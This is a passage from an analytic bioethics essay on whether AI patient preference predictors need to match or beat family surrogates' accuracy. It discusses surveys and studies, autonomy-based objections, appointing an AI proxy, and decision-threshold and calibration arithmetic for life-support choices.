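The dilemma is convincing when someone has plainly said what they want, but often there is some evidence and it is unclear. The small neural network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* predicted most of a person's choices from 20 earlier ones, though a relative who read those 20 might struggle to say what rule connected them. If scattered clues about someone's attitude to illness can be combined in the same way, a model could find something that a search and a careful reader would both miss. Nobody has shown that they can, and Marchegiani accepts that a P4's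 accuracy without direct evidence is an open empirical question.

The retriever also interprets more than it appears to. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's organ donor registration as a sign that she may not want life support, and an email calling her faith a big part of who she is as a sign that she may want it. Both are guesses about what these facts mean for Alice. Her relatives then have to weigh the mixed list, and relatives often project their own wishes onto the patient. Marchegiani also acknowledges that showing messages word for word could expose secrets, including other people's.

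But the proposal does change what a P4 has to beat. Surrogates in the accuracy studies generally had to rely on what they already knew about the patient. If they could read the patient's own words, they might do considerably better than 68 per cent. Marchegiani wants researchers to test a P4 against a retriever as well as against surrogates, and thinks the P4 would probably have to win by a significant margin to justify being less transparent. This is a serious problem for the parity standard, because a hospital that has the data to build a P4 could also give the daughter a tool for searching those data, and the fair comparison is then with a daughter who has that tool.

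### Accuracy on the questions doctors ask

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, think researchers pursuing more accurate predictions have missed a more basic requirement, clinical relevance. They write that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in real clinical care in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame what they call the "substitutive design fallacy": researchers treat predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. Their case study is neuro-intensive care, where teams have limited time to decide about patients with severe brain injuries.

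The hospital's system predicts whether the stroke patient would want CPR. A week later, his doctors may need to know whether he would accept another fortnight on the ventilator to see if he improves. An accuracy of 72 per cent on the CPR question is very little evidence of how well the system would predict his answer to this one. His daughter can listen to the new prognosis, ask what the fortnight would be like for him and change her answer. A system that matched her on a questionnaire might be no help with this decision, unless its developers had designed and tested it for questions that change with the patient's condition.

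Ferrario and colleagues are less convincing when they say that hospitals have not adopted these systems because of poor design rather than the familiar technical and ethical difficulties. Researchers had built only early prototypes, so hospitals had hardly anything to adopt.

### What accuracy patients would ask for

Patients might reasonably set the accuracy requirement themselves, since they bear the consequences of errors. In 2026, Earp and colleagues announced findings on how accurate a P4 must be for patients and relatives to be willing to use it, but had not yet published them.

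Earlier surveys mainly asked whether people want such a system. In a survey by Wendler and colleagues, summarised by Refolo and colleagues, 78.9 per cent of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. Supporters hoped for treatment closer to their wishes, a lighter burden on their surrogates, or both. Those who mainly want to spare their families might accept a system no more accurate than a relative.

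Most of the surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported the idea of using these predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made. Another was the fear that someone might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care. Higher accuracy wouldn't remove that fear, because a hospital could still choose to consult the predictor only when treatment is expensive.

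When a survey does find how accurate people require a system to be, the figure will need careful interpretation. Most patients in the 1991 study of resuscitation trusted their family to represent their wishes accurately. People with that trust may demand 95 per cent accuracy from a system because they think their relatives already achieve it. Researchers could tell half the respondents how accurate surrogates are and compare their answers with the rest. They should also ask separately about a system that advises a relative and one that overrules her. Respondents would also need to know how accurate the system is for people like them, since a system that is right 70 per cent of the time overall might be right 80 per cent of the time for some groups and 30 per cent for others.

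## Is accuracy the reason that human proxies are allowed to decide?

Accuracy is one reason hospitals let relatives decide for a patient, but it can't be the only one. Hospitals don't test how well a daughter predicts her father's choices before asking her to speak for him. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues showed that a simple rule based on opinion surveys did as well as surrogates. If only accuracy mattered, hospitals could have stopped asking most families then. If relatives' authority rests partly on something else, matching their accuracy isn't enough to give an AI system the same authority.

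### What else could give a proxy authority

In reply to Rid and Wendler's proposal for a patient preference predictor (PPP), Kim argues that many people express their autonomy by entrusting the judgement to those they love. Suppose the father had named his daughter as his surrogate and told her that he trusted her to do what was right. A doctor who followed the AI system over her objection would be overriding his decision to trust her, even if the system's prediction about CPR was correct. He may have wanted someone who would listen to the doctors, see the state he was in and decide about things he had never considered, whether or not he thought she could predict his preferences well.

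This argument works best for people who have named a proxy. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) surveyed 618 mostly younger adults online and found that fewer than one in five had named one. For everyone else, the law chooses a relative. Someone who never named a proxy may have been content with that relative or may never have thought about it.

Another view holds that the life a family shares makes it a moral unit with its own claim to decide, whether or not it can predict the patient's choice. Supporters of the PPP answer with the case of a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car crash but can expect 50 more good years with short-term treatment. No hospital would let the family refuse that treatment just because they preferred to. The example shows that a family's authority has limits, but not that it depends on accuracy. Courts can overrule parents who refuse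 a child life-saving treatment, yet few people think parents lose their authority whenever someone else would judge better.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, experienced surrogates said that because they are responsible for making the decision, they should also have the authority to choose how to make it. That responsibility can be a heavy burden. The paper cites research in which a third of relatives who decided for someone in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions.

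But the burden of deciding doesn't obviously give relatives the authority to decide. If deciding harms them this much, that could equally be a reason to take the decision off them. A better argument for letting them decide is that someone has to answer for the decision afterwards, and it would be unfair to hold a daughter answerable for a choice she had no power to change.

A daughter can also give reasons for her answer. Starke and Jox, who criticise the personalised predictor (P4), think that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding his personal reasoning, which comes from a shared history with him. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that knowing whether a patient would want treatment is helpful even if nobody knows why he would or wouldn't. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want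 to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

His family could confirm that the email exists, but not that it led to the prediction, since a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. Relatives' explanations have a similar weakness, because people who project their own wishes onto a patient may not realise they are doing it. Being able to give reasons therefore distinguishes the daughter from the system less than one might expect.

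### The case for judging proxies by results

Wendler and other supporters of the PPP think that the treatment a patient receives usually matters more than who chose it or how. They imagine a game show in which your spouse has to guess which treatment you would choose in a series of hard medical cases, and you win a million dollars if every guess is right. Most people would want their spouse to use whatever method worked best, including statistics about people of the same age or region. On this view, many patients feel the same about real treatment decisions.

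The game pays only for correct guesses, though. It can't show that patients have no other concerns, because its rules have already removed them.

Survey evidence helps the supporters more. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, earlier studies found that most patients prefer a procedure that better predicts their wishes to one that spares their family stress. Patients who want their family involved often say it is because their family knows what they want. Only 21.8 per cent prioritize family involvement even when the family doesn't know. Many people, then, seem to trust a relative at least partly because they believe the relative can judge their wishes accurately, and that belief is often mistaken.

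Supporters of the PPP accept that some patients also care how decisions are made for them. In one of their examples, an unconscious woman had not wanted her birthplace used in deciding for her. The PPP has a 75 per cent chance of predicting her choice if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it doesn't. They see a conflict between her autonomy, which favours the better prediction, and her wishes about the process, which they treat as a separate matter. They argue that how a surrogate reaches a decision is not part of the patient's life, because it is neither something she does nor something that happens to her.

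That may be right about birthplaces, but it doesn't fit the appointment of a surrogate, because the patient chooses whom to appoint. By the supporters' own test, her choice is part of the course of her life, so ignoring it would fail to respect her autonomy. Their argument is much stronger when the law has picked the surrogate and the patient never expressed a view.

### Objections from autonomy

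Whether a prediction can respect autonomy depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger et al., 2024), a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two conceptions. If autonomy is sovereignty, meaning that patients weigh the options and decide for themselves, neither a prediction nor a human surrogate supports it. A good predictor could help if autonomy is authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences.

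*Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* (2026) defends a view close to the first. It argues that a surrogate decision is legitimate mainly because it rests on the person's considered and expressed will, and that even very accurate algorithms reconstruct "probabilities, not authorship". This is a good argument for asking people while they can still answer. But if the father never told his daughter what he wanted, the argument gives her no advantage over the system, because her guess isn't his expressed will either.

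Sharadin's narrower complaint is that the PPP treats people as if their group had settled their choice. He compares it to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus has killed a man and one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, since it isn't evidence of how safely the company runs its buses.

Supporters of the PPP reply that where someone was born can be evidence of what they want without having caused it. They add that the family can correct the prediction, although this isn't true if the hospital follows it over their objection. Their third reply is that a court presumes the company is not liable, whereas for many treatments there is no presumption for a statistic to overturn. CPR is an exception, because doctors give it by default. In the father's case, the system predicted that he would want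 CPR, so the presumption supports the prediction. If the system had predicted a refusal, the third reply would not have helped a hospital that withheld CPR on the prediction alone.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, makes a more general objection. He denies both that a P4 can meaningfully respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide and that respecting autonomy only requires delivering the right treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the patient would probably have approved. That would be wrong, so acting on presumed values can't be enough.

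Earp and colleagues answer that the secret placebo undermines a competent patient's current choice, which has priority, whereas an unconscious patient has no current choice. They think autonomy can be respected to different degrees. Following a current choice respects it most, then an advance directive, then the patient's more general values, even if someone has to infer them. Relying only on other people's view of the patient's interests respects it less than any of these. They also object that Annoni's standard would condemn accepted practices, including advance directives, emergency treatment of unconscious patients and broad consent to research on stored tissue.

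This reply deals with the placebo, but the accepted practices give little support to the P4. Patients themselves write directives and agree to research. Doctors who treat an unconscious stranger usually justify it by the urgent need, without inferring anything about that person's values. If respect for autonomy is a spectrum, naming a surrogate seems to belong near writing an advance directive, and a prediction from old emails some way below it.

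Annoni would justify a P4 on grounds other than accuracy, such as honouring the patient's unique identity and relieving surrogates. Accuracy still matters for both, because a system that gives a typical answer for an unusual man does not honour his identity, and a prediction that his daughter has no reason to trust will do little to relieve her.

### Whom people want to decide

Most people in Wendler and colleagues' survey wanted a PPP to be used in decisions about them if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate, but far fewer wanted it to overrule their family. Fifty-four per cent wanted doctors to give the prediction to their family, 18 per cent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. So about nine in ten of those who supported the PPP wanted their family to be able to reject its prediction. Respondents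 were judging a hypothetical tool on the assumption that it worked, so we can't tell from the survey how they would feel about a real one that was wrong three times in ten.

Interviewers asked 26 surrogates to make the same assumption. All had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one rated the idea at least five out of ten. Some liked having a starting point for their own thinking, and a woman whose husband of over 60 years could no longer make decisions thought it might reassure people that they were not alone. Others recommended it for surrogates who knew the patient less well than they did, but the accuracy studies suggest that surrogates' confidence in their own knowledge is often misplaced.

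Twenty-four of the 26 said the surrogate should decide whether to use the PPP. The researchers see a fundamental disagreement here, since earlier surveys suggest that most patients would want an accurate predictor used even if their surrogate preferred to decide another way. They suggest that patients discuss with their surrogate both how to make decisions and which treatments they want, and consider naming someone else if the two can't agree.

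The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through clinicians at four urban American hospitals. All the participants spoke English, and 19 were women. The interviews took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

Frey and colleagues asked people directly who should decide. They randomly assigned 618 online participants to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a relative, and had them rank six ways of making a vital treatment decision. Fifty older people recruited in retirement homes did the same. In a separate study of 64 Swiss families, one member of each family answered questions about 24 medical scenarios, and the others predicted the answers, first alone and then together.

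| Who decides | Preference, from first to last | Accuracy in the family study |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate whom the patient chose | First | 68% |
| Family, by discussion | Second | 71% |
| Family, by majority vote | Third | 72% |
| Surrogate whom the law assigns | Fourth or fifth | 70% |
| Doctor | Fourth or fifth | Not tested |
| Statistical rule based on similar patients | Last | Not tested |

People ranked the options in much the same order whether they imagined being the patient or the relative. This seems to conflict with the interviews, but Frey's participants were only imagining the role and were choosing who should decide, not whether a relative could ignore the patient's wishes. The low rank of the statistical rule is also compatible with Wendler's survey, because Frey's rule would have made the decision itself, which few of Wendler's respondents wanted.

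The methods differed too little in accuracy to be ranked reliably. This was true even of chosen and legally assigned surrogates, who were the same person in only 41 per cent of cases. People evidently didn't choose better predictors than the law did, yet they strongly preferred to choose. In the eight scenarios where patients' preferences were most evenly divided, only families that discussed or voted did clearly better than chance at predicting who wanted treatment.

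Since the methods were about equally accurate, Frey and colleagues conclude that the law should give more weight to which method people prefer. Neither the online volunteers nor the retirement-home residents were representative of the Swiss population, so the exact ranking could change in a representative sample. But by the same reasoning, if an AI system only equals a surrogate's accuracy, the patient's preference should decide between them, and most patients seem to prefer a person.

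### Appointing an AI system

Some patients might prefer a P4 to a human surrogate. A woman estranged from her sons, for example, could sign a directive telling doctors to follow her P4 whatever her sons say. If naming a surrogate deserves respect because it is her choice, this choice does too, and it would give the P4 a standing that accuracy alone could not. Similarly, Earp and colleagues would make using a P4 optional, but the default when the patient is known to have wanted it.

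A patient who chooses an AI system as her proxy has to make an informed choice. If she named her brother, she would be choosing someone she had known for decades. To understand an AI system comparably well, she would need to know which records it uses, which decisions it covers, how often it is right about people like her, and whether its developers may change it. If she signs at 60 and loses capacity at 75, the hospital may be running a very different model. Her consent form could name the system she tested and require her to renew her consent after any major change.

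Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a P4-assisted living will that the patient endorses in advance, much like the draft directives Ballantyne and Style suggested. They warn that an unchecked transfer of autonomy to the system would amount to "AI paternalism". The woman would learn something about the system's judgment by reading its answers before she signed. The answers she endorsed would then have her authority, much like an ordinary directive. The system's answer to a question she never saw would still be a prediction, backed only by her general decision to trust the system.

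She should be able to withdraw that trust for any reason while she has capacity. It is harder to know what to do if she later develops dementia and says she doesn't want a computer deciding for her. A low bar for withdrawal seems better than treating the remark as a symptom and holding her to the directive. If the system is right 72 per cent of the time and its human replacement is right 68 per cent of the time, wrongly accepting a withdrawal means four fewer correct predictions in a hundred, whereas wrongly refusing one leaves her frightened and under the control of a system she no longer trusts. She could also say in the directive whether later objections should count.

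Appointing the P4 doesn't settle who is responsible for its errors. Suppose doctors follow the P4 over the objection of the patient's sons, and a letter then turns up in which she asked for the opposite. She arguably accepted the risk of honest mistakes, as people do when they appoint a friend. But she did not accept that the developer might fail to test the system on patients like her, or that the hospital might fail to notice that its data were years out of date.

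Earp and colleagues want relatives and the medical team to stay responsible for treatment decisions. This is hard to combine with a directive that forbids them to overrule the prediction, because they would be responsible for a decision they did not control. One compromise would let a named person reject the prediction only on specific grounds, such as a later statement by the patient or a fact missing from her records. That person would be responsible for checking those grounds, while the developer and the hospital would be responsible for the quality of the system.

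Few people are likely to appoint an AI system to decide for them, since few now write advance directives or name a surrogate. The system would have no authority from patients who had not appointed it.

### Predictions in a best-interests decision

A predictor needs much less authority if it only helps someone judge what would be best for the patient. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend this use in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*. They argue that, even granting an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information, predictions could make best-interests decisions faster, more consistent and more accurate. Such decisions are common in intensive care, and developers could use this less controversial setting to test how well predictors work.

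The proposal avoids much of the dispute about autonomy because nobody has to present the prediction as the patient's own decision. The father's likely wish becomes evidence about what would be good for him, alongside his prognosis and the burdens of treatment. A statistic about similar patients can be such evidence, just as a survival rate can. His daughter or doctor still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Even the surrogates who didn't need a forecast because they decided based on the patient's interests might find it informative.

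It is harder to measure whether the system improves these decisions. Researchers can compare a prediction of the father's choice with his stated answer, but they have no such answer against which to check a judgement about his interests. He might say yes to CPR only because he overestimates his chance of surviving it, and correctly predicting that answer could then lead his doctors to a worse decision. The doctors would also have to decide how much weight to give his predicted wish. If they nearly always followed it, the system would in effect be deciding for him, even though he never appointed it.

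## Should the required accuracy rise with the stakes?

Higher stakes do not by themselves call for a more accurate AI system. If a doctor must rely on either the system's prediction or the patient's daughter's prediction, and both make the same kinds of error, the one that is right more often is the better guide, however much depends on the decision. The accuracy a system needs depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, whether there is a safer option than acting on the prediction, and how well we know the system's error rate. These often change as the stakes rise, which is probably why people feel strongly that important decisions need more accuracy.

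### The chance at which to act

Let W be the cost of wrongful withholding (no CPR for a father who wanted it), T the cost of wrongful treatment (CPR for a father who would have refused it), and p the chance that he wants the treatment. If the doctors treat him, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)T. If they withhold treatment, the expected cost is pW. Treating is at least as good as withholding when

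(1 − p)T ≤ pW, which is the same as p ≥ T / (T + W)

If wrongful withholding is nine times as bad as wrongful treatment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The doctors should treat him if there is at least a 10 per cent chance that he wants treatment, and withhold it only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that he doesn't.

The formula doesn't always favour treatment. A man who dreads years on a ventilator more than an early death might think wrongful treatment four times as bad as wrongful withholding. His threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), so doctors should put him on a ventilator only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that he wants it.

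Medical researchers have long used this kind of reasoning to decide when a diagnosis is likely enough to justify treatment. They can also work backwards from a person's threshold to find out how he weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor could similarly ask a healthy person how sure the hospital should be that he would refuse CPR before withholding it. If he says 90 per cent, he considers wrongly withholding CPR nine times as harmful as giving it against his wishes.

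### How the more accurate predictor can do more harm

Accuracy weights all errors equally, so it can rank a more harmful predictor above a less harmful one. For example, if wrongly withholding treatment does nine units of harm and wrongly giving it does one, a predictor that is right about 80 patients in 100 does 180 units of harm when all 20 of its errors are wrongful withholding. A predictor that is right about only 70 does 30 units, a sixth as much, when all its errors are wrongful treatment.

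Real predictors make both kinds of error, but the ranking can still change. Of the 100 invented coma patients in the earlier example, 75 would refuse treatment and 25 would want it. Their surrogates made 16 errors of each kind. The table compares following the surrogates with two rules that ignore them.

| | Accuracy | Wrongly withheld | Wrongly treated | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost at 3 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 |
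|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone | 75% | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| Follow the surrogates | 68% | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 |
| Treat everyone | 25% | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate rule is the best. When one kind is three times as bad as the other, the surrogates do best, and when it is nine times as bad, the least accurate rule does best by a wide margin.

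Asking these surrogates is worthwhile only if wrongful withholding is between about 1.8 and 3.7 times as bad as wrongful treatment, because outside that range their answer can't change what the doctors should do. For example, if wrongful withholding is nine times as bad, the doctors should treat any patient with more than a 10 per cent chance of wanting treatment. A patient whose surrogate predicts "no" still has a 21 per cent chance of wanting it, so the doctors should treat whatever the surrogate says.

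Hardly anyone would accept a policy of treating everyone in a hopeless coma when three-quarters of them would refuse, which is a good reason to doubt the 9 to 1 ratio for these patients. The ratio is easy to defend for someone with a fair chance of recovery, but much harder to defend for someone who will never wake, because treatment would do so little for him even if he wanted it. A hospital therefore can't apply one ratio to every decision.

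A standard score for comparing predictors by the cost of their errors is net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines as

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. For treatment preferences, a true positive is a patient who wants treatment and gets it, and a false positive is one who gets it against his wishes. At a threshold of 10 per cent, t / (1 − t) is one-ninth, so nine unwanted treatments cancel out one wanted treatment. Following the surrogates scores 0.07, treating everyone scores 0.17 and withholding from everyone scores 0. If developers published the score for a range of thresholds, hospitals that weigh the errors differently could each choose the predictor that scores best at their own threshold.

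### Confidence about one patient

The threshold formula needs the chance that this particular father wants CPR, and a system's average accuracy doesn't provide it.

Suppose that two systems each predict that 1,000 patients would refuse a treatment, and that each is right about 720 of them. The first assigns 72 per cent confidence to every prediction. The second assigns 96 per cent to 400 predictions and 56 per cent to the other 600, and these confidence levels match how often the predictions are right. If wrongly withholding treatment counts as nine units of harm and wrongly giving it counts as one, doctors need more than 90 per cent confidence to withhold it. With the first system, they treat everyone, including the 720 patients who would have refused, which adds up to 720 units. With the second, they withhold treatment from 400 patients, 16 of whom would have wanted it (144 units), and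 treat the other 600, 336 of whom would have refused it (336 units). The total is 480 units, a third less than with the first system, although the two are equally accurate.

This works only if the second system is calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right. If it reported 96 per cent confidence about the 400 patients but was right about only 80 per cent of them, doctors who relied on that figure would wrongly withhold treatment from 80 people. The resulting harm would be 720 units, compared with 320 if they had treated all 400.

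Calibration isn't enough either. The first system was perfectly calibrated, but it gave the doctors no information about how one patient differed from another. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* warns that calibration can't show whether a model is useful for a clinical decision, even when combined with discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from those who won't. Usefulness also depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

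Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over the patients in the test, so it can hide differences between groups. For example, predictions made with 90 per cent confidence could be right 95 per cent of the time for most patients but 60 per cent of the time for a small minority.

Patients' own inconsistency limits how confident a well-calibrated system can be. If patients give the same answer 80 per cent of the time when asked again, and all are equally inconsistent, even the best possible predictor would be right only 89 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated system could then never report the 90 per cent confidence needed to withhold treatment when wrongly withholding it counts as nine times as bad as wrongly giving it. But some patients' preferences are much firmer than others', and a system is useful at a demanding threshold only if it can identify those patients.

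### Why the size of the stakes cancels out

Suppose that a relative is wrong with probability h, the AI system is wrong with probability s, and every error causes a loss L. The expected loss is hL from relying on the relative and sL from relying on the system, so the system is better whenever s is smaller than h. Because L multiplies both sides, the comparison is the same for a small loss, such as a disappointing dinner, as it is for a death.

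The threshold formula has the same property. If both errors become a hundred times worse, T / (T + W) does not change. An AI assistant that pays its owner's bills might lose £4,950 by paying a forged invoice, or incur a £50 late fee by leaving a genuine one unpaid. It should pay only if it is at least 99 per cent sure that the invoice is genuine. If the invoice and the late fee were both ten times as large, it would still need to be 99 per cent sure.

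A fixed cost turns the usual intuition upside down. Using the system may cost an amount K each time, for example for staff to obtain permission and collect the father's records. The system is then worth using if sL + K is less than hL, which means that

h − s > K / L

The left-hand side is the gain in accuracy. If the harm from an error is ten times the cost of using the system, the system must be more accurate than the relative by over ten percentage points. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a gain of just over a tenth of a point is enough. The system that scores 72 per cent when relatives score 68 is worth using only if the harm from an error is more than 25 times the cost. On this reasoning, it would be worth using to decide whether to restart the father's heart, but not to choose his meals.

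That conclusion sounds wrong to most people, and they are partly right. The calculation assumes that the doctors must follow either the relative or the system, that every error is equally bad, and that everyone knows both error rates.

### When higher stakes do demand more

The first assumption fails whenever there is a third option, such as looking for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analysed a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat immediately or test first, and derived two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test between them.

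In a simplified version, the stakes matter again if someone can find out for certain what the father wants, at a burden c. Treating him without finding out is then better only if (1 − p)T is less than c, and withholding is better only if pW is less than c. With T = 1, W = 9 and c = 0.3, the doctors should withhold treatment if the chance that he wants it is below about 3 per cent, treat if it is above 70 per cent, and otherwise find out. If both errors become ten times worse while the burden of finding out stays the same, they should withhold only below 0.3 per cent and treat only above 97 per cent, so acting on a prediction requires far more confidence in both directions. This is the clearest case in which higher stakes justify a higher requirement, and it covers many of an AI assistant's decisions, because its owner can usually answer a message.

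Higher stakes also tend to make the two errors less equal. If a system orders the wrong lunch, it hardly matters whether it chose soup for someone who wanted salad or the reverse. With life support, one error may end in death, while the other may leave time to correct it. The confidence needed for the action that would be worse if mistaken rises, and the confidence needed for the other falls by the same amount. A hospital that required 90 per cent accuracy for all life-and-death decisions would therefore be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. For example, if wrongly withholding CPR is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, even a small chance that the father wants CPR is enough reason to give it, but the hospital would refuse unless it was 90 per cent sure.

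The third assumption, a known error rate, is the least realistic, because a hospital has to guess how well a score on hypothetical questions applies to its own patients. This uncertainty doesn't automatically count against the system. If relatives are wrong 32 per cent of the time, and a new system is equally likely to be wrong 20 or 40 per cent of the time, the system's expected error rate is 30 per cent, so a hospital that had to choose today would make slightly fewer errors on average by using it.

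But the hospital could test the system first and keep whichever turns out better. Half the time it would adopt a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise it would stay with relatives, who are wrong 32 per cent of the time. The average error rate is 26 per cent, so the test would prevent 40 errors over 1,000 decisions. The test is therefore worth up to £2,000 if each error costs £50, and up to £2 million if each costs £50,000. High stakes justify spending much more on testing a system's accuracy, even if they don't change the accuracy required.

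Higher accuracy thresholds also require larger tests. To be 95 per cent sure that a system's most confident predictions are right at least 90 per cent of the time, researchers would need to see about 30 such predictions in a row be correct. For 99 per cent, they would need about 300. None of the small studies of preference predictors could have established 99 per cent accuracy, even with a perfect score. A further problem is that errors don't average out when many decisions share one system's flaw.

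### Standards of proof and the sliding scale

Courts seem to demand more certainty when more is at stake. A claimant in a civil case usually must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which Missouri required in the Cruzan case before a family could stop a patient's tube feeding.

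How much worse one error is than the other explains this pattern better than the size of the stakes does. In a dispute over a debt, wrongly ordering payment and wrongly refusing it are about equally bad, so the threshold is about 50 per cent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold of 10 / 11, or about 91 per cent. Courts don't use a number, but they keep the standard fixed within each kind of case. In England, claims for a few hundred pounds and for hundreds of millions both succeed on the balance of probabilities, and contested speeding charges and murder charges both need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

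Medicine has a standard that varies more openly with risk, the one for judging whether a patient can still make his own decisions. Hospitals must make this judgment before turning to a surrogate, and many clinicians use a sliding scale, on which a riskier choice requires a more capable patient for the choice to count. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) traces the debate to a 1984 article by Drane and quotes an English judgment that adopts the idea: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." A patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment would have to meet a much higher standard than one choosing between two similar antibiotics.

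Supporters say the scale balances two errors, much as the threshold formula does. A hospital can obey a patient who doesn't understand what he is choosing, or overrule one who does. As the possible harm grows, the first error becomes worse relative to the second. Berens and Kim found this argument in seven of the 41 publications they reviewed, though supporters rarely explained in detail how the balancing works.

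*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists, describes what this can mean in practice. An assessor judged that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity. Two different people assessed her, so the lower estimated risk may not fully explain the change. If it does, the judgment changed because of new information about the food rather than any change in her ability to make decisions.

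Wicclair objects that if the standard for competence depends on the risk of the option a patient picks, the same patient may be competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it. He argues that this asymmetry makes no sense as a claim about ability, and that it lets doctors call patients incompetent whenever they disagree with them. Buchanan and Brock (1986), whose *Deciding for Others* is an early defence of a risk-based standard, accept the asymmetry. Brock later argued that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning, so a patient might be capable of one and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes the asymmetry as fairly widely accepted but still disputed.

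Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, accepts only part of Wicclair's argument. If a person has authority over a choice, their decision stands whichever option they pick. So a patient who isn't competent to refuse an operation isn't competent to accept it either, and if he changed his mind, the doctors would still need a representative's consent. But the bar can still be higher for the whole choice when one of the options is dangerous. That seems the best version of the sliding scale, since it keeps the extra caution without making the patient's right to decide depend on what he decides.

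Wicclair's objection doesn't apply to a system that only makes predictions, because such a system has no decision-making authority to divide. At 9 to 1, a doctor can act on a prediction that the father wants CPR and disregard an equally confident prediction that he doesn't, just as someone might take an umbrella when there is a 20 per cent chance of rain. The objection does apply to a proxy the patient has appointed. If the father chose his daughter to decide for him, a hospital that accepts every "yes" from her but demands proof for every "no" is treating her as a source of evidence and ignoring the authority he gave her. The same would be true of an AI system he had appointed. Den Hartogh's solution fits an appointed proxy better, since the hospital can ask more of the proxy before any dangerous decision, whichever answer it expects.

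Critics of the scale often support a different version of it, in which high risk requires stronger evidence that the patient is competent but not a higher level of competence. In the review by Berens and Kim, 12 publications support only this version, compared with 22 that would raise the required level itself, and none of the critics attacked it. Writers disagree about whether the two versions differ in practice, but for AI systems they clearly do. A hospital that raises the required accuracy from 72 to 85 per cent may rule out every possible system, because patients are so inconsistent. Developers can meet the requirement if the hospital keeps 72 per cent but asks them to show it in 2,000 patients like its own.

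Some writers suggest that people demand more ability for risky decisions only because those decisions are usually more complicated. Parker, who also criticises the scale, replies that a very dangerous procedure can be simple and a safe one complicated. Predictions, too, can be easy when the stakes are high and hard when they are low. Most people would refuse life support in a hopeless coma, so that choice is easy to predict although a life depends on it. But people who have lived with a partner for 40 years can't predict which kitchen design their partner would like.

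### Whose costs count

Somebody has to choose the ratio of 9 to 1. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, writing about treatment decisions in general, point out that the threshold for treating depends on the values clinicians and patients use. Those values can differ a great deal. A hospital may fear a lawsuit over a death more than a complaint about unwanted treatment, or it may want to free the bed. The daughter may dread being the one who let her father die. Under substituted judgment, W and T should reflect how bad each error would be by the father's own standards. The hospital's expenses can count as part of K, but if they affect W and T, the system will predict the father's wishes and then act on somebody else's.

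The surveys behind Shalowitz and colleagues' simple rule give a rough idea of how people weigh these errors. Many Americans would want treatment for even a 1 per cent chance of an acceptable recovery. By the threshold formula, they think missing such a recovery is at least 99 times as bad as going through treatment that fails. Someone who would want treatment only if it had at least an even chance of success weighs the two errors equally. A predictor that applied one ratio to both people would get the decision wrong for at least one, even if it knew which outcomes each valued.

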